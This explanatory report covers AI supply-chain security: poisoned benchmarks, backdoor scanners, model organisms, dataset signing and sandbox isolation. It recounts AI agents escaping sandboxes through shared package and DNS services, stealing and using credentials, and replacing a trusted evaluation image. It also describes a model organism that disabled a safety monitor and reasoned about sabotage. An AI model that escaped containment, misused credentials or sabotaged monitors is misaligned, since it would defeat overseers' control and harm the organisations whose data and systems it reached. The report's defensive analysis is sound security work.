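Some experimental coding agents rewrite their own tools after attempting a benchmark and keep the changes that raise their score. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) tested whether a poisoned benchmark could make such agents write unsafe code afterwards. This kind of poisoning changes the agent's tools and can leave the model's weights unchanged.

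The results were mixed. In one version of the benchmark, agents could include a backdoor in their solutions but gained nothing by doing so. The attack failed completely with both models tested on a self-modifying system called DGM. A second version had hidden tests that a solution could pass only if it contained the backdoor. Two other systems, one running a Qwen model and the other Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked out what their failed solutions were missing but did not turn this into a general rule for writing code.

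A benchmark about YAML, a common format for settings files, did change the agents' habits. They learned to load YAML files permissively and kept doing so in new tasks where safe loading would have worked. Permissive loading can allow the same kind of attack as pickle, so an agent with this habit might write software that an untrusted file could take over. The habit would also be easy to overlook, because human programmers make the same mistake.

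### Finding and removing backdoors

Laboratories screen training data for harmful content, but researchers at Anthropic reported in October 2026 that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. The finished model therefore needs checking as well.

That is difficult because an AI model learns its behaviour from data, whereas developers give ordinary software explicit instructions, a difference that Banerjee, who writes for the compute policy team at the research group IAPS, points out. Poisoned examples may leave no obvious trace in the weights.

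In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that looks for backdoors in models whose weights are available. The company identified three signs of a backdoor (The Hacker News, 2026). First, the model processes the trigger largely in isolation from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less random. Second, it tends to memorise its poisoned examples and can be made to reveal them. Third, it may respond to incomplete or approximate versions of the trigger, which gives a defender more chances to find the trigger.

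AI News reports that the scanner was tested on 47 models with backdoors, including versions of Phi-4, Llama-3 and Gemma. It detected 36 of the 41 trained to produce a fixed sentence, or about 88%. In the harder cases, where the trigger made a model write insecure code, the scanner recovered working triggers for most of the models. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

These are good results for a scanner that does not need to know the planted behaviour in advance, but they are not good enough to rule out a backdoor in a downloaded coding agent. The scanner missed about one in eight of the easier cases, and a coding agent's backdoor is probably more like the harder ones. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even if the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

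Microsoft found that frontier agents could identify the unusual changes in weights edited by a method like Lazarus. This may not help much with poisoned data, because ordinary training changes many weights slightly, so a learned backdoor would probably stand out less.

Retraining a suspect model on clean data often fails to remove harmful behaviour. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several earlier experiments on this. In one from 2024, researchers fine-tuned agents on poisoned records of tool use, and the harmful behaviour could survive further fine-tuning on trustworthy data. In another from the same year, some backdoors survived both reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. The adversarial training may have taught the model to recognise the backdoor's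 trigger more precisely, so that it behaved better in the developers' tests while keeping the backdoor.

Restoring a checkpoint from before the suspect data entered training is safer than trying to repair the model. The laboratory can restore one only if it kept the checkpoint and knows when the data was added.

### Shared datasets and deliberately misaligned models

Alignment researchers are particularly exposed because so much of their work depends on fine-tuning. A small team may take an open model, train it on a few thousand examples and measure whether it has become more honest. Teams often reuse each other's examples, which saves time and makes results easier to compare, but also means that one altered dataset could affect several groups' papers. A large company can pay people to check where its data came from, but a few graduate students working towards a conference deadline probably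 can't.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* cites research in which fine-tuning on a small number of adversarial examples overcame the safety training of production-scale models. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training as a side effect. A team that sees its model become less safe may therefore attribute the change to ordinary fine-tuning and never suspect that the data was poisoned.

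Researchers also make misaligned models on purpose to test whether their methods find the problem. They call these "model organisms", after the animals biologists study in laboratories. Anthropic has published an open replication of one such model from its auditing game, in which teams look for a model's hidden objective.

Some model organisms misbehave in ways that would be serious outside an experiment. Anthropic describes an audit in which a model had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model disabled the monitor's detection of misalignment by making the relevant functions return empty results. In another transcript, a model's reasoning mentioned a "hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic". The audit dealt mainly with overt sabotage, and Anthropic suggests studying subtler sabotage in future work.

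A model organism would be a good place to hide a real backdoor. Researchers expect it to misbehave, so if they see it do something harmful, they will probably blame the goal its creators documented. Experiments on sabotage also require giving the model tools. If a team is using an altered copy that a stranger uploaded, it is giving those tools to a model with a hidden backdoor. Teams should therefore run model organisms in a sandbox, even when they think they know exactly what is wrong with the models.

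### How a planted change could pass for a discovery

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on a shared collection of cooking questions, and the model starts lying about its instructions. The team might conclude that narrow training on a harmless subject can cause general dishonesty. But if someone planted examples in the collection that taught the model to lie, that conclusion is wrong, even though the team measured the model's dishonesty correctly.

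Other researchers would not necessarily find the result absurd, because genuine findings in this field can be just as strange, so surprise alone is a poor reason to reject one. Clarke and colleagues mention earlier work in which fine-tuning on archaic bird names made some models adopt a 19th-century persona, an effect that would be hard to predict from reading the names.

Repeating the experiment with the same files would not expose the planted examples either. Every team would get the same result, and each repetition would make the supposed discovery look stronger. A better check is to write a new set of cooking questions without copying from the old one. If the dishonesty disappears, the original examples should be inspected closely. They still might not have been planted, since small differences in wording or in the mixture of data can change what a model learns.

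Tests of safety methods are vulnerable too. Suppose researchers develop a way to remove backdoors and test it on a shared model with a documented trigger. After treatment, the trigger no longer works, so they report success. If the model had a second, undocumented trigger, the test would not detect it. Other laboratories might then use the method on their own models and do fewer checks afterwards. This could do more damage than invalidating a single paper, because it would weaken safeguards that others rely on.

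### Demonstrations and real cases

There appears to be no confirmed public case of an outsider using poisoned examples to put a backdoor in an AI laboratory's model. The work of Zhang, Souly and Clarke consists of demonstrations in which the researchers chose the poisoned data, controlled the training and knew what to look for afterwards. A real attacker would have to get the examples through someone else's filters and might never learn whether the backdoor worked.

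*Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen Lazarus used in real attacks either, but that statement covers only edited weights. The ByteDance case involves a real training project, but the former colleagues' most serious allegation is that someone altered a shared model's weights, and they do not allege that anyone planted training examples.

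A suspected backdoor attracted attention in October 2026, after one of Alibaba's Qwen models tried to upload something to a server in Beijing. Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) describes how the security company replayed the moment 64 times. Repetition is useful because agents sometimes do odd things by mistake. A backdoor would be more likely if the uploads depended on one particular detail of the task and stopped when investigators removed it. Scattered attempts to contact different servers would look more like confusion. Even proof of a backdoor would not show whether it came from the developer, an employee or a stranger's dataset.

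The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Security companies found malicious pickles on Hugging Face because scanners could detect the harmful instructions in the files. A backdoored model gives correct answers until its trigger appears in the input, and most people who download a model probably never search for a trigger. To prove a case of poisoning, investigators would need to find the trigger, identify the training examples that taught the model to respond to it, and trace who supplied them.

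## Signatures and records of where data came from

Investigators can trace a poisoned example to its supplier only if somebody recorded where the data came from and what happened to it on the way. A hash shows whether a file has changed. A signature shows who vouched for it, and an attestation describes how it was made.

### A dataset that passes through three hands

A university group might download the physics teacher's ten thousand questions, remove duplicates and publish the cleaned version, which an AI laboratory then trains on. Chains like this are common. *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* (Stalnaker, 2025) points out that a model may train on several datasets or on collections of datasets, and that each dataset has its own supply chain.

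The teacher first runs her file through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short code. With SHA-256, a common choice, the code is 64 characters long. Changing one digit in the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. She publishes the code, and the university group calculates it again from its own copy. If the codes match, the group has exactly the file she hashed.

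But if she posted the hash on the same page as the data, an intruder with access to that page could replace both. So she also signs the hash. She makes the signature with a private key that she keeps secret, and anyone can check it with a linked public key. An intruder who has taken over only her web page can't make a valid signature for a changed file.

The group then removes 400 duplicates. The remaining 9,600 questions form a new file with a new hash, so the teacher's signature no longer matches, and the group signs the new file. The laboratory can confirm that the group signed those 9,600 questions, but not that any of them came from the teacher.

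An attestation supplies that link. It is a signed statement about one step, in this case that the group ran a particular version of its cleaning program on the file with the teacher's hash and got the file with the new hash. The laboratory writes another attestation connecting the cleaned file to the weights it trained. If the group discovers a year later that someone broke into its server in March, the laboratory can look up every model that used a file the group made that month.

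The laboratory can also rerun the group's cleaning program on the teacher's signed file. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, the new output's hash should match the group's. If an intruder rewrote forty answers on the group's server, the hashes will differ.

| What went wrong | Would a hash on the download page reveal it? | Would a signature? | Would attestations? |
|---|---|---|---|
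| The download damaged the file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An intruder replaced the group's file and the hash beside it | No | Yes, unless the intruder also had the group's key | Yes, with the same exception |
| The group cleaned an outdated version of the teacher's file | No | No | Yes |
| An intruder changed answers on the group's server before the group signed | No | No | Only if someone repeated the step |
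| The teacher's own answers were wrong | No | No | No |

NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), guidance from cybersecurity agencies in eight countries, gives the same warning about the last two rows. Hashes and signatures compare data with its source, so they don't reveal changes made before publication. Good records would let the laboratory trace the data to the teacher, but someone would still have to check whether her physics is correct.

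### Web datasets that change after someone lists them

Some large image datasets, such as LAION-2B, are lists of web links with captions. Each laboratory downloads the images from the original websites, perhaps years after the curators made the list. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one controls what its old links lead to.

According to CISA's May 2025 guidance on AI data security, Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that about $1,000 would often have bought an attacker control of enough of a dataset to poison it effectively. For one dataset, COYO-700M, $60 could have been enough.

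Curators can make later changes to a picture detectable by recording its hash when they list it. The downloader recalculates the hash and discards any picture that doesn't match. This also discards good data, because a website that merely resizes a picture changes its hash, and the losses probably grow as the list ages. Inspecting the changed pictures would save some, but few laboratories could do that for a list of 700 million.

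A hash can't reveal bad data that was already in a file when the hash was computed. Wikipedia, for example, publishes a copy of its pages twice a month at predictable times. Someone can make a bad edit just before a page is copied, and the copy will keep it even after editors correct the live page. CISA cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. It suggests copying pages in random order, or delaying the release until reviewers have seen recent edits.

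General web crawls are even harder to verify, because nobody approved an original version to compare them with. For these, CISA suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. That makes an attack harder, but it would also exclude rare picture-caption pairs.

### Signing models and datasets

A model usually consists of several files, and signing each one separately would let someone combine validly signed files from different versions. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that avoids this, from an industry group called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The signing program lists every file with its hash, then signs the whole list once. The signature goes in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model.

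The list can include datasets. In April 2025, two months before OpenSSF published the format, Google (2025) still described signing datasets as a future goal. But the format proves only who signed the files and that they haven't changed since. In June 2025, fields for the sources of the training data and the hardware used were still only planned. That September, the industry paper *Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025) still described tamper-proof records of this kind as something to build towards.

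Signing also requires people to look after their keys, and many do it badly. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined Maven Central, a Java software registry that requires signatures. In 2023, 97.1% of its files were signed, but only 72.9% of the signatures were valid. More than 99% of the failures involved public keys, usually because a key had expired, was missing or was faulty.

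Sigstore, a free signing service, spares people the work of protecting a long-term key. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as one from Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to that account. Anyone who takes over the account can therefore sign as its owner. Sigstore also enters signatures in a public log, where account owners can look for any they didn't make. According to *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), people made 46 million signatures in the 13 months after Sigstore's public release in 2021.

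OpenSSF's format works with Sigstore and with ordinary keys, so a company can keep whatever system it already has.

### Recording how someone made a file

in-toto, a framework from ordinary software development, provides a common format for attestations. Each statement identifies files by their hashes and describes what someone did with them. A project's owner can also specify which steps must happen and who may carry out each one. If the university group's file arrived without a signed statement for the cleaning step, or with one from the wrong person, the laboratory's check would fail.

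SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how much others can rely on these statements. At level 1 of its scale for building software, a record only has to exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign the record, and level 3 requires that service to prevent its users from forging one. SLSA's records use the in-toto format.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which oversees in-toto, moved the project to its most mature category in April 2025. But both schemes were designed around software builds, which typically turn source code into a program within minutes. Cleaning a large dataset may take days on hundreds of machines, and some cleaning programs remove slightly different items each time they run. A laboratory could still record a job whose output varies, but it couldn't check the record by rerunning the job and comparing hashes.

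Much of the work on signed records for AI training is still at the research stage. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) mentions several systems. AIBoMGen writes signed records while a model trains, including in-toto attestations and hashes. AICert ties the training settings, the datasets' hashes and the finished model to a proof from the computer's hardware. An intruder who controls the server can sign a false ordinary attestation, but a hardware proof could show that a different program had run. It could not show that the data was good.

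### Describing datasets and listing components

In 2024, the industry consortium MLCommons released Croissant, a format for describing datasets. A Croissant file gives a dataset's name, creators and licence, the location of each data file, and how the files fit together as tables. A loader can use this description where it might once have needed a loading script. The description can include a checksum for each file, but without a separate signature, anyone who can edit the description can change the checksums too. Croissant descriptions are common because Hugging Face creates them automatically for many datasets. These automatic descriptions cover only what can be worked out from the files, which doesn't include how the owner collected the data.

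A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software. Companies use it mainly to check whether they have a component that someone has just reported as dangerous. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) names SPDX and CycloneDX as the two widely used formats.

SPDX began as a way to track software licences. Dublin Core's *Software Package Data Exchange* notes that SPDX became an international standard in 2021 and that version 3.0 added profiles for AI and datasets, so the 2021 standard doesn't cover them. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) describe how they extended SPDX in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*. By February 2026, version 3.1 was a release candidate, meant for testing, according to Bennet (2026) in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*. It raises the number of relationship types that an inventory can record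 from 59 to 76. The industry body Ecma has published CycloneDX, which also has fields for models and datasets, as a standard.

Either format could record that the laboratory's dataset came from the university group and, before that, from the teacher. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif objects that neither format provides a cryptographic way to verify this history. Signing the inventory only proves who wrote it. The draft, which is not an adopted standard, proposes a chain of signed attestations from the training data to the model's output.

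### How many people use these schemes

NVIDIA is the clearest example of adoption. It has used OpenSSF's format to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) adds that Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, has also integrated the format. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) shows that the signing software was still labelled "alpha" in that version, from October 2025.

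Signatures are useful only if someone checks them, and NVIDIA doesn't say how many customers do. It instructs users to download the public certificate from the same service that supplies the model. If an intruder replaced the model, a customer who had already saved the certificate could detect the change, but a first-time customer would have to trust that the intruder hadn't replaced the certificate as well.

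Hugging Face lets users sign each saved change, or commit, but hardly any did when researchers last counted. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* examined 2.02 million commits to models there in 2023 and found about 1,240 signatures, of which Hugging Face's website marked 296 as valid. The company did not publish users' public keys, so outsiders couldn't check the signatures independently or find out why the others had failed.

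Signing is more common in software generally. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion public code commits. GitHub automatically signs many changes people make on its website, so the share that people deliberately signed is probably lower. Only 0.02% of the signatures used Sigstore or a similar certificate. Maven Central's much higher rate suggests that a site gets signatures mainly by refusing unsigned files.

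Inventories for AI models have a different problem, which is that there is often little to put in them. SPDX's *Implementing an AI BOM* (2024) described adoption as slow and many inventories as incomplete or inaccurate. Erfan and colleagues automatically generated inventories for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and only 38,542 inventories (39%) named any dataset.

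Even 54 is a generous score, because 20 of the 100 points are for basic fields that the tool filled in for every model. The tool also checks only whether a field is empty, so a false dataset name would score as well as a true one. Because the researchers made these inventories themselves, the study doesn't show how many developers publish their own.

### What official guidance asks for

Most laboratories probably do less than CISA's May 2025 guidance recommends. CISA recommends keeping a signed, append-only database of where data came from. The creator of a dataset should sign the original, and anyone who changes it should sign the new version. Whenever a training run uses the database, the laboratory should check the database's certificate and stop the run if the check fails. CISA also wants suppliers to certify that their data contains nothing they know to be compromised, but an honest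 supplier could unknowingly certify poisoned data.

The guidance recommends adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples when there are only a few of them. Later experiments by Souly, Clarke and their colleagues showed that this can fail.

The eight-country guidance from March 2026 advises organisations to quarantine and test outside data before it enters their internal systems. NCSC-NZ also asks them to keep a register of the exact model versions they have tested and approved, and to require inventories for AI systems.

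In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a minimum list of what those inventories should contain. It has ten entries for each dataset, including a hash, a licence, any other dataset it derives from, and its provenance. The provenance entry covers who contributed the data, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, and, for synthetic data, the method that produced it. This is close to what the laboratory would need to trace the physics questions, but far more than could be supplied for most of the models in Erfan's study. The group adds that an inventory is not enough security by itself and has to be connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

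CISA's general rules for software inventories, updated on 29 July 2026, are less demanding. They now require a hash for each component, and authors must say when they don't know something or are withholding it. But an inventory may leave out files that aren't code, so one that meets the minimum could omit every training dataset. CISA refers readers to the G7 list for AI and adds no AI requirements of its own.

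All of these documents are advice. The G7 group calls its list "not mandatory", and CISA writes that its minimum elements create no new requirements. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding and requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a software inventory in their technical documentation. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of its duties apply from December 2027. The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but nobody could use a summary to check whether a particular file had changed. A laboratory that wants more from a supplier can require it in the contract, as NCSC-NZ recommends for security requirements in general.

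### Stolen tokens and abandoned names

In July 2026, agents used stolen Hugging Face accounts to publish malicious datasets. The stolen tokens gave the agents the owners' upload permissions. If Hugging Face had automatically signed every upload on behalf of the account that made it, the malicious datasets would have had valid signatures, and the data workers would still have opened the files.

A signature that needs a separate login would have been harder for a thief to get. With only a Hub token, the thief could upload a file but couldn't log in to the owner's Google account to sign it through Sigstore. A laboratory that accepted only datasets the owner had signed this way would have rejected the upload. Hugging Face's preview service has to accept new users, so an attacker could pass a signature check there by signing a malicious dataset under their own name.

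A model's name can lead to the wrong files even when nobody steals an account. Hugging Face identifies a model by its owner's account name and the model's name. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* explains that after an owner deletes their account, someone else can register the old account name and recreate the model's address. A program that downloads the model by name would then receive the new owner's files. Unit 42's *Model Namespace Reuse* describes this risk for researchers' code and cloud companies' model catalogues. Unit 42 reported it to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but says it still threatens any organisation that relies on names alone.

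Hashes work well here if the laboratory recorded the hash of the model it originally tested, because the replacement won't match it. The real owner's corrections won't match either, so someone has to review and approve each update. A signature also works if the laboratory recorded whose signature to expect. Checking only that the signature is valid wouldn't help, because the new owner can sign files too.

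Inside OpenAI, agents replaced a trusted CyberGym image with their own image of the same name. An evaluation system that requested the image by its hash would have rejected the replacement.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor is a startup that recruits experts in fields such as medicine, law and literature to help produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In April 2026 it confirmed a security breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data, according to Nolan's Fortune article *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). The attack reached Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source library that programs use to connect to AI models. Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to a WIRED report cited in TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026).

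Records of origin could not have stopped the intruders from reading Mercor's files. An inventory of Mercor's software would have helped once the compromise was known, by showing which systems contained LiteLLM and which version each had. An attestation for the LiteLLM release might have helped earlier, if the attackers had built their version outside the project's usual build system and Mercor had checked the attestation before installing it. If the attackers had controlled the build system, the attestation could have looked normal.

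Mercor confirmed that data may have been exposed, but its customers would also want to know whether anyone had altered the examples they were training on. If Mercor had signed each batch on delivery and the customer had kept the hash on its own systems, the customer could show that an old batch had not changed since delivery. For a batch delivered while the intruders had access, the hash would prove only that nothing had changed since Mercor signed it. To check for earlier changes, the customer would need a record made when each expert submitted their work, stored somewhere the intruders couldn't reach.

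Records that detailed would create a new privacy risk, because they would show which doctor or lawyer wrote each answer. An intruder might want that information as much as the answers. Mercor could give customers a code number for each expert and keep the list of names on a separate system.

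## Isolating data workers and limiting their credentials

A preview service such as Hugging Face's has to open files from unknown users, so signatures and records of origin can't keep out every malicious dataset. Its operators should assume that an attacker will eventually take over a data worker, and work out beforehand what that attacker could reach.

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, says that designers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, normally expect someone to break out, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. Horatau argues that OpenAI did not make this assumption when it tested models trained to exploit software flaws.

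### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

Containers on the same machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls every program's access to memory, files and network connections. A program in a container sends its requests directly to this kernel. If the kernel has a flaw the program can trigger, the program may gain control of the machine and every other container on it.

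iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* concludes for this reason that "containers don't contain". It adds that a common remedy, called user namespaces, may make matters worse. User namespaces let a program act as an administrator inside its container without having those rights outside. But they also let it use parts of the kernel that ordinary programs can't, which gives an attacker more code to search for flaws.

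gVisor, a sandbox developed by Google, puts a second, smaller kernel between the container and the real one. This second kernel answers most of the program's requests itself and passes on only a limited set. An attacker therefore has to break gVisor first, and then still has few ways to attack the real kernel.

The extra step takes time. In *The True Cost of Containing* (2019), Young, Zhu and colleagues found that simple requests to the kernel took 2.2 times as long under gVisor, large downloads took 2.8 times as long, and opening a file took 216 times as long. How much this matters depends on how many files the dataset has. A worker that opens one large Parquet file would lose little time. If opening 100,000 image files normally took one second in total, it would take more than three and a half minutes under gVisor. Google has since reworked how gVisor handles files, so current versions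 should be faster.

A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud services, creates very small virtual machines called microVMs. According to The Stack, an attacker who takes control of the kernel inside a microVM still doesn't control the physical machine. The attacker would have to find another flaw in the software that imitates the computer, including its disks and network cards. Agache, Brooker and colleagues reported in *Firecracker* (2020) that a microVM could start running a program in under 125 milliseconds and used less than 5 megabytes of extra memory, which is a small overhead for most data workers.

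MicroVMs can fail too. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI set teams of its strongest models to attack its new research environment, and some of them escaped from microVMs by combining several flaws. Others passed signals between separate machines through timing differences in shared hardware. OpenAI sent fixes to the developers of gVisor, the Linux kernel and two other container projects, but a laboratory benefits only once it installs them.

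None of these sandboxes, including microVMs, would have stopped the first successful attack on Hugging Face in July, because the worker returned a file it was allowed to read.

### Blocking outbound traffic

Egress control limits what an intruder can do with stolen secrets. The usual method is to block all outgoing connections except the few the worker needs. The firewall has to run outside the worker's machine, because an intruder with full control of the machine can change any rules stored on it. For this reason, OpenAI has added controls meant to stop a research workload from changing its own network boundary.

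Even a short list of permitted connections can allow too much. The July agents communicated through Hugging Face's own public datasets. According to noze, when they could not send other traffic out directly, they relayed it through an open proxy that someone had hosted as a Space on the site.

A worker that converts datasets could run without a network connection. One process would download the dataset without opening it and leave it in a folder. The worker would read that folder and write its tables to another, and a third process would collect the tables and publish them. Only the worker would interpret the untrusted file, and it could send data out only through its tables. A stolen password could still get out in a row of the preview, as one did in July, so the worker's machine must not hold any passwords.

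This arrangement is awkward for very large datasets, because a worker that previews 100 rows needs only a small part of a remote file but has to wait for a separate download of the whole file. It is also awkward for datasets that consist of web links, because the worker has to contact whichever websites the owner listed. Hugging Face checked those addresses against a list of permitted ones, but noze reports that the check covered only remote addresses and not locations on the worker's own disk, which is where the July dataset pointed.

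### How a shared service can undo isolation

Suppose a laboratory runs 500 sandboxes with no internet access and lets programs inside them install software from one shared package store. The store has to contact outside sites to get new packages, so one flaw in it could give all 500 sandboxes a way out. Stronger sandboxes would not help, because the laboratory permits traffic between them and the store. If programs can also leave files or names in the store, programs in separate sandboxes can use it to communicate.

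OpenAI's environment failed in this way. According to its technical report, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its test sandbox on 9 July, and a second agent did the same that night. OpenAI's network controls blocked the second agent when it tried to reach the internet, but it then got out through the package service. The Stack, writing before the report appeared, said that OpenAI had not blamed the design of its sandboxes in its disclosures up to then. The report shows that one layer of the sandbox had also failed, but that failure alone did not get the agent online because the network controls still worked.

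A safer package store would copy packages from an approved list on a schedule and could not fetch anything at a sandbox's request. Programs could read from it but not write to it. Researchers would have to wait for any package that wasn't on the list, which is presumably why many laboratories prefer a store that fetches packages on demand.

Sandboxes commonly share other services besides the package store. According to Constantin, one of OpenAI's models got online through a badly configured DNS server during a training run on 20 September, two months after the company began its repairs. OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days. DNS servers turn website names into numerical addresses, and almost every network has one. People rarely think of them as a way out of a sandbox, so they are easy to overlook when securing one.

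### What the worker's credentials can open

An intruder on a worker can use the credentials stored there and request temporary ones from the cloud provider's metadata service. According to noze, the July agents did so, and Hugging Face afterwards blocked its containers' access to the service across the cluster.

noze also reports that the connector whose single credential opened several clusters had full administrator rights because of a mistake made when someone set it up. No sandbox can correct that. The stolen VPN key was similarly broad and brought 181 of the company's devices within reach. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends credentials with few permissions and short lives, and monitoring for programs that start to use their credentials in unusual ways.

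To see how much these limits can achieve, suppose a preview service holds 40,000 private datasets, and each of its workers opens a new one every 30 seconds. An attacker uploads a malicious dataset, takes over one worker, and goes unnoticed for 60 hours, roughly as long as the agents spent inside Hugging Face.

With broad credentials, the worker's settings contain a token that can read every private dataset and a storage key that can overwrite every converted copy. Neither expires. The attacker copies both in the first minute and can then use them from another computer, so shutting down the worker achieves little until someone also revokes both credentials.

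In the narrow version, a separate service gives the worker a new token for each job. The token lets the worker read one dataset and write one preview, and it expires after ten minutes. The attacker's first token is for the malicious dataset, which the attacker already owns. But the worker keeps running and receives a token for someone else's data every 30 seconds, which adds up to 120 datasets an hour, or 7,200 over the 60 hours.

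The remedy is to destroy the worker after every job and start a new one. Starting a microVM would add less than half a percent to the running time of a 30-second job. Loading the libraries that read the data would probably add several more seconds, so the total increase might be 10% or 20%.

| | Broad credentials | Narrow credentials, worker keeps running | Narrow credentials, new worker for each job |
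|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's datasets the attacker can read in the first minute | 40,000 | 1 or 2 | None |
| After 60 hours | 40,000 | About 7,200 | None |
| After the operator shuts the worker down | Keys work until someone revokes them | Last token expires within ten minutes | Token expires within ten minutes |

The service that issues the tokens holds the broad rights, so it becomes the most valuable target. It is much easier to defend than the worker because it never opens a dataset. It only checks which job sent the request and which dataset belongs to that job.

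### Separate clusters for untrusted files

Even a worker with no useful credentials shares a manager with the rest of its cluster, and the July agents exploited this to spread. A laboratory can avoid this by opening untrusted datasets in a cluster that runs nothing else, with its own accounts, its own cloud project and no credentials that other clusters accept. An intruder who took over the whole cluster would get the other untrusted datasets waiting for conversion.

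The converted tables still have to leave the isolated worker, and the production systems should treat them as untrusted because an attacker may have controlled the worker that wrote them. They are safer than the original files in one respect, since the laboratory can accept only a single simple format and so has one loader to secure instead of a dozen.

A separate cluster costs money and needs maintenance. A small academic group would get most of the same protection from a rented virtual machine that holds no credentials and is deleted after each conversion.

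### Working credentials inside public datasets

Limiting a laboratory's own credentials does not protect its systems from credentials that strangers have left in the data. Truffle Security, which makes a tool for finding leaked secrets, searched every public dataset on Hugging Face (Ayrey, 2026, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*). It checked 187 million files and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked. They were in 6,003 datasets, or about 1% of the total if that total was close to the half a million Hugging Face counted in 2025.

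Many of the credentials give access to nothing important. A large share of the 8,594 working database logins seemed to belong to tutorials and hobby projects. The median MongoDB database held 2.8 megabytes, though the largest held 617.7 gigabytes. Truffle also found 8,557 keys to Google cloud projects, including one that gave administrator rights over a cluster. One credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data, which Truffle estimates covers 3.7% of the world's population, though it has not yet published the details.

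Credentials that let someone change software are probably the most worrying for a research pipeline. Truffle found 223 GitHub tokens that could change any code their owners could change, 318 Docker Hub tokens that could replace container images, and 237 Hugging Face tokens with write access. Anyone with one of those Hugging Face tokens could alter a dataset under the token owner's name.

The July agents needed only the 14 Hugging Face credentials they found in one public dataset. OpenAI's report shows that other agents had already found six exposed Hugging Face tokens in May and used them to create a repository, so the July discovery was not just luck.

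Deleting a leaked key from a dataset does little once people have copied the data, so the owner has to revoke the key. Ayrey traces one working Amazon key to a person who pasted some code into a chatbot. A research collection of chatbot conversations included the exchange, and about 18 copies of it then appeared on Hugging Face. A laboratory that downloads such a dataset can search for secrets and remove them before a model trains on the text or an agent reads it. Blocking egress adds a second protection, because an agent that finds a working key can't use it without contacting the service.

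### Repairs at Hugging Face and OpenAI

Closing the two entry points protects Hugging Face only against the attacks it already knows about. Its stricter rules for starting containers and its block on the metadata service should help more against the next flaw, because they limit what intruders can do regardless of how they got in.

OpenAI's repairs are harder to follow because its technical report lists finished work and work in progress together under the heading "Changes made". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company already required stronger sandboxes for untrusted code and had removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges. It also says that "a significant number" of workloads for its coming Astra model were still paused until they met the new standard. Eight days later,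 OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) said the company was still "implementing" the sandboxes.

| Measure | August 2026 | Progress by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual-machine sandboxes | Required for research containers from 20 July, with some workloads waiting to move | OpenAI's own agents escaped from some of them in tests, and OpenAI sent out fixes |
| Two independent network layers, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster | Partly in place | Frontier training no longer has live internet access |
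| Hardened shared services | Package service removed, others "being isolated, restricted, or replaced" | The DNS lapse of 20 September showed that at least one had been missed |
| Faster shutdown | In development | A stop order takes effect within 35 seconds |
| Constant testing by OpenAI's own models | First assessments under way | One large exercise completed |

The two network layers matter because either can fail. If a firewall at the sandbox and another at the cluster each had a one in a hundred chance of containing an exploitable mistake, and the mistakes were unrelated, both would fail about once in ten thousand cases. But if the same team set up both from the same faulty list of permitted services, they could easily fail together. OpenAI's stated aim is that compromising a single workload or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet. The September lapse suggests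 it had not achieved this everywhere.

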